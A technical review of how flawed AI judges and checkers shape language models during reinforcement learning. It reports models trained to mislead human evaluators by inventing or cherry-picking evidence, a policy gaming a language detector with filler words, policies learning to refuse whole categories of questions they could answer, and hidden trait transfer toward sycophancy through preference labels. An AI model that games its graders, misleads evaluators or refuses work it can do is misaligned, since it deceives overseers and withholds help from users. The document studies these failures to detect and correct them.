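An earlier experiment suggests that human judges have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program, and its reward depended only on the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten to judge a program.

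People approved the models' output more often after training, by 6 to 14 points depending on the setup, but accuracy barely rose. On story questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of people who accepted its answer rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests people wrote for them.

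In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, first posted in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. They found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so in most cases the policy had too little text to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. When they repeated one of the story setups with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward.

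Chandna and colleagues also tested their new setup with the text cut as before. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the older model or its prompt must have contributed to it. They didn't repeat the human study. In their reply, the original researchers say that many training pipelines cut long texts, and that they withheld the story on purpose because people with little time can't check a long text either.

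The critique weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary human feedback. But a reward model that isn't given the story is a clear example of a judge that has no way to determine the correct answer, and the policies trained on it learned to produce arguments that people found convincing.

### Admissions of doubt and long answers

None of these experiments shows whether policies stop admitting doubt, because every task demanded a definite answer. The pass rate formula does show when they would. If the judge accepts "I don't know" with probability $u$, a policy earns more by guessing whenever

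$$a\,t + (1-a)\,f > u$$

If the judge is perfect and the policy has a 21% chance of being right, guessing earns more reward than saying "I don't know" only if the judge accepts "I don't know" less than 21% of the time. Zhou's judge accepted about 72% of all answers before training and 94% after, so the policy would have kept admitting doubt only if the judge accepted those admissions even more often. That threshold rises as the policy's guesses become more convincing.

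A judge can reduce this pressure by giving the policy credit for admitting doubt, but too much credit teaches it to avoid questions it could have answered. No fixed amount of credit is right for both easy and hard questions.

Long factual answers raise a similar problem, because the policy decides how many claims to make. Suppose each extra claim adds $g$ to the reward unless the judge recognizes it as false, in which case it costs $c$. If the policy's extra claims are right 60% of the time and the judge catches one false claim in five, it catches 8% of all extra claims. The average effect on the reward of adding one is

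$$0.92\,g - 0.08\,c$$

Adding claims therefore raises the policy's expected reward unless the penalty is more than 11.5 times the bonus. With a judge that catches every false claim, that threshold falls to 1.5 times the bonus. Under the weaker judge, the policy would learn to write longer answers in which 40% of the added claims are false, without any loss of knowledge. The experiments on math and code can't test this because each answer has a single result to check.

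## True answers rejected: what the policy carries to new questions

Unlike a false acceptance, a false rejection gives the policy no wrong answer to exploit, and in many experiments it only slows learning. The harm depends on how the policy can avoid being rejected. If a judge rejects answers in a certain format, the policy can switch formats. It can't switch questions, so if a judge rejects right answers to one kind of question and "I don't know" earns some reward, the policy can learn to stop answering that kind.

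### Right answers that automatic checkers reject

Most measurements of false rejection concern checkers, programs that compare a final answer with an answer key by fixed rules. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 math answers that a common checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

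Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested them on four checker setups, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. In one library's default setup, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a period after the answer could be enough to cause one. Policies don't write all these variants equally often, so the figures aren't error rates for training.

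Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker found no right answer for 50% of the problems, although only 35% really had none, and the policy learned nothing from that 50%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck rejected answers during training. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark they had built from problems with hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose by 10 points. The average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points, or 1.6 with a second policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also uses a small language model to recheck rejections, so a small judge can correct this error as well as cause it.

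In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built false rejections into a checker for decimal sums. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a certain LaTeX bracket, the policies stopped using the bracket and ended up about as accurate as policies trained without errors. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A policy cannot avoid rejection this way if a checker rejects every answer in a whole domain. Egashira and colleagues point out that the policy then gets no useful signal in that domain and stops improving there.

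*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that language-model judges err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In one comparison it cites, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A developer can make a judge accept fewer wrong answers by requiring more confidence before it accepts an answer, but the judge then rejects more right ones.

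### Strict judges and the answers they must reject

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied the consequences in 814 training runs. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short trivia questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run trained a policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public question sets, then tested it on about 750 others. The runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 and LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

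The graders included an answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. These judges were about as large as the policies or larger, so the study doesn't test small judges. Each received a question and an answer, but no reference answer, and output a probability that the answer was right. Two further graders were Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the open judges, this time with the reference answer in its prompt.

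At the default threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only a fixed share of the untrained policy's answers, and they call these settings cuts. The 50% and 35% cuts accept 50% and 35% of those answers, and the key-matched cut accepts as many as the answer key does.

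A strict cut forces any grader to reject right answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. Llama was right on 83% of its answers to training questions from PopQA, one of the three sets, so the 35% cut rejects at least 58% of its right answers. The judge only determines which ones. To reach that cut, the Qwen3.5 judge needed a threshold of 0.98. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, which counted as a rejection.

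The table shows Llama's results on new PopQA questions. True reward is the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right. The last two columns cover capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire, that Llama named correctly before training. They give the share it refused (answered "I don't know") after training. The first is for training with the Qwen3.5 judge, and the second is for training with random rejections that made Llama abstain about equally often overall.

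| Cut of the Qwen3.5 judge | Abstains | Wrong answers | True reward | Former-state capitals refused | Refused with random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 1% | 18% | 81.7 | 0% | 3% |
| Key-matched | 26% | 6% | 81.0 | 42% | 5% |
| 50% | 48% | 2% | 74.3 | 88% | 33% |
| 35% | 61% | 0.4% | 69.0 | 98% | 54% |

With the key-matched cut, Llama already loses 42% of these capitals. The cut otherwise looks sensible, since it removes two thirds of the wrong answers and barely reduces reward.

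### Verdicts on single answers stay with their questions

A policy learns the wrong answers that its judge rewards, but mostly for the questions it trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

A grader with no pattern in its errors gave the same result. It used a hash of the question and answer to choose about 35% of wrong answers to reward, so the same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. After training, it rewarded 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions but only 35 to 36% on new ones, which is chance. On the training questions, the policy learned particular falsehoods. A wrong answer that the untrained Llama gave in 2 to 7 of 32 samples became its final answer 20.7% of the time if the grader rewarded it, and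 0.5% of the time if not. Most of this learning came from repeating the same questions, so fewer passes over the data would reduce it.

Correct verdicts also have little effect beyond the questions they were given on. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy. They had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, exactly as often as the trained policy did. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline in true reward. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-guided judge 1.0 above, but neither difference was statistically clear.

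Training with the three best-informed graders changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers in every hundred from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Much of this was a side effect of training, because a grader built only from the policy's own answers before training produced similar changes. The better graders improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points more than that grader did, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions. A reward can only favor answers that the policy already produces, and on a new question the policy can rely only on its own confidence.

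### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the Qwen3.5 judge at its 35% cut rejected eleven of those twelve answers. Yue and Vance tested the policies on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge, it refused to answer 98% of the 187 questions and about 1% of the 65. With the other three judges tested this way, it refused 89 to 94% of the questions about former-state capitals. The Qwen policy refused 53 to 82% of them across all four judges.

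Strictness explains part of this. With random rejections at the same overall abstention rate, Llama lost about half of the former-state capitals at the 35% cut, but hardly any at the key-matched one. The rest could have come from something else about the judges, such as how they treated wrong answers, so Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a grader that rejected right answers on exactly the training questions where the Mistral judge had rejected them, and rewarded wrong answers at random. Llama then refused 96% of the former-state capitals, compared with 94% under the live judge. They also trained Llama with a version of the grader that rejected right answers on the same number of questions, chosen arbitrarily. Llama then refused 95% of the former-state capitals but also 60% of the present-day ones, so the judge's choice of questions had made Llama treat the two groups differently.

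In the most direct test, they kept the copied rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers. The table shows how many of the new questions about former-state capitals the policies then refused. The first two columns of results use the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut, and the last uses the Qwen3.5 judge's at the key-matched cut.

| Of the twelve, rejected | Llama, 35% cut | Qwen policy, 35% cut | Llama, key-matched cut |
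|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each figure averages two or three runs, but the contrast is too large to be sampling noise. At the key-matched cut, Llama's three runs refused 0%, 1% and 13% when all twelve answers were accepted, and 79%, 93% and 100% when all twelve were rejected. They abstained on only 6 to 8% of ordinary test questions. Training on twelve questions still involved nearly 500 scored answers, because each question came up about five times, with eight sampled answers each time.

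Twelve verdicts can produce a swing from 5% to 90%, but a typical judge at that cutoff may not have so large an effect. The live Qwen3.5 judge rejected six of the twelve, and Llama's refusal rate ranged from 10% to 68% over five runs. With two of the other judges, Llama's refusal rates were only 3% and 7%.

### Why the policy goes further than its judge

The judges rejected many, but not all, former-state capitals. At the 35% cut, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. It refused 62% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

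The reward suggests a simple explanation. If the policy can recognize a kind of question but can't tell which individual answers the judge will accept, answering earns on average the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. With the OLMo judge, answering earns an average of 0.16 on former states and 0.54 on present-day ones. Although these rates differ only moderately, the best policy always says "I don't know" to the first kind and always answers the second.

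This calculation gets the direction right but not the details. Yue and Vance tried a similar expected-reward rule, and it did not explain the differences between judges. At the key-matched cut, the Qwen3.5 judge would have rejected only 30% of Llama's former-state capitals, so answering should still have earned more reward than refusing, yet Llama refused 42% of the time. The policy trains on only a few examples, and the judge can reject a larger share of those than it does overall. Here it rejected half of the twelve.

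This mechanism depends on the option to abstain. Normally a judge does no harm by marking down every answer to a question equally, but here "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5 however the judge scores the other answers. When seven of eight sampled answers are right but rejected and the eighth is "I don't know", the "I don't know" gets an advantage of 2.65 and each right answer gets −0.38. Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, did not reward abstaining.

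In such a group, GRPO's scaling gives the same advantages whether "I don't know" earns 0.5 or 0.1. To test the effect of the reward's size, Yue and Vance dropped the scaling, raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85 and left the judges at their default thresholds. With the Qwen3.5 judge, the policies then kept nearly all the former-state capitals, but the Qwen policy answered 33% of new questions wrongly, twice as many as with the answer key.

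### The refused answers are still there

Yue and Vance next blocked the words "I don't know" while the trained policies wrote their answers. Llama, trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge, then gave the right capital for 94% of the former states whose capitals it had refused to name. Across all four judges at that cut, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for the Qwen policy. Training had changed whether the policies answered without removing most of their knowledge.

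When a checker rejects right answers to every kind of question, the policy can become less accurate as well as learn to refuse. On NQ-open, another of the three sets, the answer key matched strings against short references and rejected 37 to 39% of right answers. In four of six runs, the Qwen policy ended up replying "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, the policies from those four runs were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained policy. False rejections can teach a policy to stop answering if it earns a reward for abstaining, but may only slow learning if it has to answer.

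### Why the usual totals hide the loss

A developer who watches only accuracy and the abstention rate would probably not notice that a policy had stopped answering a category of questions. At the 35% cut, policies trained with judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. The judges changed which known answers the policies refused but hardly changed how many. Former-state capitals are also rare in an ordinary test. Llama knew 11 of them among the 750 test questions, so refusing all 11 would raise its abstention rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

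The same loss appeared for questions of the form "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance chose these questions because the judges had often rejected answers to them in training and Llama had refused half of the five test examples. They then tested new questions of this form that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples. The policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of these, compared with 42% for those trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key. The Qwen policy's figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. Only 85 questions qualified for Llama and 70 for the Qwen policy. At the key-matched cut, the judges did no more damage than random rejections.

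Combining judges didn't help. A majority vote of all five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the policies refused 85% and 95% of new former-state questions. The judges came from different developers but largely rejected the same right answers. On PopQA, at least two of three other judges rejected 76 to 88% of the right answers that any one of them rejected. The vote was better than a single judge at telling right answers from wrong, so a looser threshold might have avoided the problem. One such threshold would have rejected only two and four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

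### The form of an answer spreads as well

A model can use full sentences or bold type to answer any question, so when training rewards these forms, the habit easily carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that usually rewarded wrong answers if they had at least five words. In all eight runs, the trained models then gave longer answers to new questions.

To compare different errors, they divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

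| What the grader did | Share of the effect seen on new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejected right answers, as strict judges do | 17–27% |
| Rewarded long answers even when wrong | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to eight kinds of question | 77–87% |

Judges' own false rejections fall in the middle because they depend only partly on the kind of question. The capitals are therefore an extreme case, and most of a judge's false rejections affect new questions less. The table also doesn't show that rejections spread better than acceptances, an idea that Yue and Vance tested directly and found no support for. How far a bias spreads depends on whether the policy can recognize the pattern, as with any bias tied to a visible feature.

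A preference for form can even help. After training with the OLMo judge at its default threshold, Llama's answers to NQ-open questions grew from 15 to 29 characters on average, mostly because they became full sentences. Among the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got 34% right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Sonnet's audit decided which answers were right. Yue and Vance read fourteen answers and found that the audit had been too generous on a few, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

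### The policy's own answers as a grader

Since little of a grader's knowledge reached new questions, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge or an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and question set, the true reward averaged 0.2 points lower than with the real answer key. The Qwen policy refused to answer 9% of the former-state capital questions it knew the answers to, and the Llama policy refused 11%.

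The method fails when a policy is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, the third question set, the Qwen policy's answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, and training with its own vote scored 3.4 points below training with the answer key. Requiring 27 agreeing samples fixed this, but a developer needs some labeled questions to find the right threshold. Knowledgeable graders still produced better results on average. Training with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than training with the policy's own vote, and training with the reference-guided judge scored 3.1 points higher.

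### How far the findings extend

The study is a recent preprint, and its main results depend on the training setup. When Yue and Vance removed the KL penalty, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with the penalty. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from 75% to 39%. The finding that wrong verdicts affect only their own questions may therefore not hold for a policy trained without the penalty. LoRA may also limit how much a policy changes, and the study doesn't compare it with full training.

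A further 446 runs used three smaller policies. For two of them, the effect of rewarding wrong answers was again mostly limited to the questions on which those answers were rewarded. The effect of judges' rejections again spread to new questions, but more weakly. For the third policy, which was trained without the KL penalty, rewarding wrong answers also affected new questions, because the policy had learned the form of reply that its judge accepted.

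All these policies gave answers of a few words, and it's unclear whether longer answers would produce the same kind of loss. Yue and Vance made a first attempt to find out, using 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, which a policy could answer or refuse. The judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in any category, so the task couldn't test the mechanism, and they trained no policies on it.

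## Judge traits that pass through labels with no visible sign

Comparing the answers a judge favors with the ones it doesn't could reveal a preference for length, bold type or certain kinds of question. Some experiments suggest that a judge can also pass on a trait when the answers it ranks contain nothing related to that trait.

The idea comes from research on imitation, where one model trains on another's output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number lists from a copy of itself whose system prompt expressed a love of owls. The trained model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers use the term "subliminal learning" for a student model picking up its teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait.

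Training a policy on a judge's labels for one kind of prompt can shift the policy's answers to another kind, even though the judge writes nothing for the policy to imitate. This can happen because a real policy produces all its answers with the same weights. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't capture this effect, because it reweights the answers to each prompt separately. Under that formula, a judge's taste in number lists would change only the policy's number lists.

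### Number lists ranked by a judge that loves cats

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The policy, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of a number list for each prompt. The other copy was the judge. For each continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$, they computed the judge's log-probability twice, once with a system prompt about loving cats and once with a neutral one, and took the difference:

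$$\Delta s(y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{cat prompt}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{neutral prompt})$$

In each pair, the continuation with the largest difference was the winner and the one with the smallest was the loser. The researchers trained the policy on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. They then asked it to pick its favorite of five animals, wording the question 50 different ways, and recorded the probability of each option.

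A control policy learned from pairs that the neutral judge had ranked by log-probability alone. Another policy learned from the cat pairs with winners and losers swapped. If training on number lists changed the preference for cats whatever the labels were, the normal and swapped policies would shift in the same direction. The results for three animals were these, probably in percentage points, though the paper gives no unit:

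| Judge's animal | Normal labels, against control | Swapped labels, against control | Gap between the two | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

For cats and lions, swapping the labels reversed the shift, which suggests that the labels carried the preference. For pandas, there was almost no effect. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with, but they can't fully explain the result.

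In the second round, the trained policies wrote new lists, the judge ranked them, and training continued. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, although the abstract reports that traits strengthen over repeated rounds. The gap grew only with supervised training on a single list from each pair, where it had started much smaller (for lions, for example, it rose from 2.26 to 3.72).

The judge supplies 4.3 bits of information with each label, more than the single bit that Magistrali and colleagues describe, because it also chooses which two of the five lists to compare, and there are 20 ordered ways to choose them. The choice favors the lists on which the cat prompt made the most difference, and subtracting the neutral score removes everything else the judge responds to. A developer who wanted useful labels would not choose lists this way or subtract the neutral score.

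### Transfer through a judge's full score

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Each model's judge was a copy of that model from before the GRPO training, given a favorite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The models being trained wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and the reward was the judge's full log-probability for each list. Any list that named a relevant animal got the lowest reward in its group.

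GRPO also shifts a policy's stated preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferred animal, and these shifts varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of that animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs. Both policies in a pair had the same starting weights and prompts, but their judges preferred different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. After 80 training steps, they compared the two policies on how much more probable "sloth" was than "lemur" in fixed sentences about the policy's favorite animal.

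Kim and Choi tested 48 setups, combining two policies, two ways of giving the judge a preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two setups because the untrained policy too rarely produced a valid list. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. Six of the 17 used only numbers. On a looser test, the policy moved toward the judge's animal in 22 setups and away from it in two. Chance would produce about two in each direction.

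The effect is real in this setting but very small. In a typical setup with transfer, the odds of "sloth" against "lemur" differed between the two policies by a factor of about 1.07. If one policy gave the two names equal probability, the other would give "sloth" 51.7%.

The policies' answers hardly changed in the 12 setups where Kim and Choi sampled them. In two setups, the policies differed in the expected direction, by 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points, and in another they differed by 1.3 points in the opposite direction. None of these differences is significant after correction for the number of tests.

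### Four conditions for transfer

Let $B$ be the policy's log-odds of naming the judge's animal over the other one. One GRPO step changes it by roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\, k_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_i$ is the advantage of list $i$, and $k_i$ is the side effect on $B$ of making list $i$ more probable. The sum works like the covariance that predicts other kinds of drift, except that the lists themselves don't show the behavior. Kim and Choi use it to divide transfer into four stages, each of which can fail.

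The first, emission, requires the judge's preference to show in its scores. Judges scoring invented words favored those that shared letters with their animal's name. When judges scored numbers, they favored larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size. Much of this depended simply on the animal's name appearing in the prompt. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in six setups, the policy still moved toward the animal the judge was told to hate in three of them.

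The second stage, absorption, requires the favored lists to have a positive $k_i$, meaning that learning to write them also makes the animal's name more probable. Whether they do depends largely on how the policy's weights happen to connect the two. For Llama with number lists and a judge that favored elephants over tigers, the match was strongly negative. The estimated transfer was also negative, but not statistically significant.

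The remaining stages are transfer and behavior. The small pushes have to add up over 80 steps, even though the policy's lists change as it learns and the match between scores and side effects can appear or reverse. The resulting shift must then reach the wording the policy would use in an answer. One setup had twice the transfer of another but no change in sampled answers, because its shift didn't reach the capitalized singular name that begins a direct answer.

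These measurements are more useful for explaining the results than for predicting them. Absorption measured before training correlated moderately with the size of the transfer. But when Kim and Choi used it to predict which setups would show significant transfer, they were right 57% of the time. Predicting no significant transfer for every setup would have been right 61% of the time.

To test whether the judges' disagreement caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges in a pair and split the reward into the average of the two scores and the remaining difference. Removing only the difference eliminated the transfer in both setups they tried, while the policies still moved about as far from their starting point. But removing it also gave the two policies in a pair identical rewards, so no consistent gap between them was possible. The test therefore confirms that the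 gap came from the judges but gives little evidence of how. Doubling the difference would have been more informative if the results had been clear, but transfer rose in one setup and fell in the other, and neither change was significant.

Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and again had them score only numbers or invented words. By the end of training, the policy's description of its own manner had shifted significantly in six of 12 setups, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. For example, Qwen became more likely to describe itself as harsh. The choices implied by its scores moved by at most about one percentage point, and Kim and Choi did not test whether it wrote harsher replies.

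### Judges that don't share the policy's base model

Subliminal learning from a teacher's text depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Cloud and colleagues prove that if both started from the same weights, a small step of imitation moves the student toward its teacher, or at least not away from it. In their experiments with different GPT models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other.

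The same seems to be true of judges. When Kim and Choi had Qwen judge the Llama policy and Llama judge the Qwen policy, they found no significant transfer in any setup. The judges' scores did reflect their favorite animals, but the judges favored different strings than the policy's base model did. Two 8-billion-parameter judges also favored different strings, even when they came from the policy's own model family, and produced no detectable transfer in 16 combinations.

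Each setup with a judge from the other family had only eight pairs of runs, too few to rule out a small effect. Pooling all 46 gives a stronger comparison, with an average transfer of 0.002 for judges from the other family and 0.016 for judges that shared the policy's base model. (On this scale, 0.035 corresponds to the factor of 1.07.)

Only one judge in the study, the Llama judge of the Qwen policy, was smaller than its policy. The results are still reassuring about small judges in general, because a model with fewer parameters can't start from the same weights as the policy. The risk appears greatest when a developer uses a copy or an earlier version of the policy as the judge, as in the self-labeling experiments that produced long answers. A small judge trained to imitate the policy might also be risky, since Cloud and colleagues found that closely matched behavior could replace shared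 weights in a simple image classifier.

Deliberate selection can also pass traits between models that don't share a base model. Logit-Linear Selection chooses pairs from an existing preference dataset according to how a biasing prompt shifts a teacher model's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs chosen this way from real preference data made several different models more sycophantic or misaligned than DPO on randomly chosen pairs did. Unlike number lists, the answers in these pairs were in ordinary language, so different models could have learned from features they can all detect.

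The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a study of open models, attributes the original effect to LoRA, the partial training method that Yue and Vance used. If so, results from LoRA may not apply to full training.

### Log-probability scores and ordinary verdicts

In both main experiments, the judge's score was the log-probability it assigned to a list, a measure of how likely the judge was to write that list itself. Most judges instead read an answer and output a verdict or a rating. A log-probability reflects even small differences between lists, and GRPO's scaling preserves the lists' ranking. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the part of the score that depended on the animal was only 0.4 to 4% of the judge's total effect. A rating in whole points would probably hide most differences that small, although averaging the possible ratings, weighted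 by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, would keep some of them.

Magistrali and colleagues first tried ordinary verdicts. They asked the judge which of two number lists better reflected its "inner preferences" and averaged its verdict probabilities over both orders of the lists. They then trained one policy on the resulting labels and another on the same labels swapped. If the trait had passed through, the first policy would have favored the judge's animal more than the second did in most of the 50 wordings. This happened in 0% of the wordings for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

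Magistrali and colleagues read this as a sign that written verdicts resist the effect. But 0% means that the policy with swapped labels gave cats a higher probability in every wording, a consistent difference in the wrong direction. They also gave the biased system prompt to a judge that had already learned its preference from a biased teacher's number lists. With that judge, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas.

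Each figure compares only two trained policies, and the error bars cover variation between the 50 wordings, not between training runs. In Kim and Choi's experiments, chance differences between runs were so large that comparing a single pair of policies gave almost no evidence about whether a setup passed on the trait.

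## Correcting a known bias in the labels

Most of a judge's biases depend on a visible feature of the answers, and a developer can measure and correct these biases before training starts. The developer has to measure each judge first, because biases vary so much between judges that a correction made for one can add a bias to another.

### Edit one feature and judge again

In the basic test, the developer takes pairs whose better answer is known and changes one feature without changing the content, for example by padding the worse answer, adding headings to it, or swapping the display order. The judge then compares each pair again, and the developer counts the verdicts that changed. Some verdicts also change between identical runs, so the developer needs to run the unedited pairs a second time as a baseline.

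Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran tests of this kind on 18 judges. They drew 500 human-labeled pairs for each of 12 biases. For features such as length, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the feature and the better one lacked it. A stronger model then discarded pairs whose better answer had changed. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that turned wrong, for some of the judges:

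| Judge | Accuracy before edits | Length | Formatting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | n/a |

The last two are reward models, so they have no order to swap. They were equally accurate on the original pairs, but across all the edits that applied to them, one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%.

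However, the measure ignores verdicts that the edit turned from wrong to right, so a developer should count changes in both directions. The Skywork model lost 288 correct verdicts and gained 243, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B lost 886 and gained 416, which is clearly a bias.

Including the baseline run, the test requires three verdicts per pair, plus the rewriting. It doesn't work if the rewriting changes the quality of the answers. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

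### Judging both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, which doubles the number of judgments. If the reward gap between the answers is $\Delta r$ and the judge adds a bonus $c$ to whichever comes first, the better answer's log-odds are $\Delta r + c$ in one order and $\Delta r - c$ in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives exactly $\Delta r$. Averaging the probabilities, which is more common, also removes the position bias but shrinks the gap. With a reward gap of 1 and $c = 2$, it gives the better answer a probability of 61%, instead of the 73% that an unbiased judge would give.

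A judge that outputs only a winner provides no log-odds to average, and developers often drop the pairs on which its two verdicts disagree. The remaining labels are more reliable, but few of them cover pairs that are close in quality. If the same judge samples its verdicts according to the formula, it picks the same answer twice on 73% of pairs with a reward gap of 3 but on 23% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B was consistent on 69% of chat pairs and 47% of software pairs, so 2,000 calls on 1,000 pairs would yield 690 chat labels or 470 software labels. Developers can keep the inconsistent pairs by recording them as ties if the training method accepts ties.

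Agreement between the two orders also does not rule out other biases. A judge that favors long answers does so in either order, so its length-based verdicts pass the filter.

### Changing labels and dropping pairs

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 650 of them. In a human-labeled sample of the same pairs, the longer answer wins 55% of the time. If that rate holds for all 1,000 pairs, at least 100 labels have to change from the longer answer to the shorter one. The true number may be higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. A judge with 200 wrong labels in favor of the longer answer and 100 in favor of the shorter one would also pick the longer answer 650 times, but 300 labels would have to change. With 200 human labels, the 55% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the minimum could be anywhere from about 30 to 170 labels.

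Assume the simplest case, in which exactly 100 labels are wrong and all of them favor the longer answer. The developer's options then work out as follows:

| Correction | Pairs left | Longer answer wins | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
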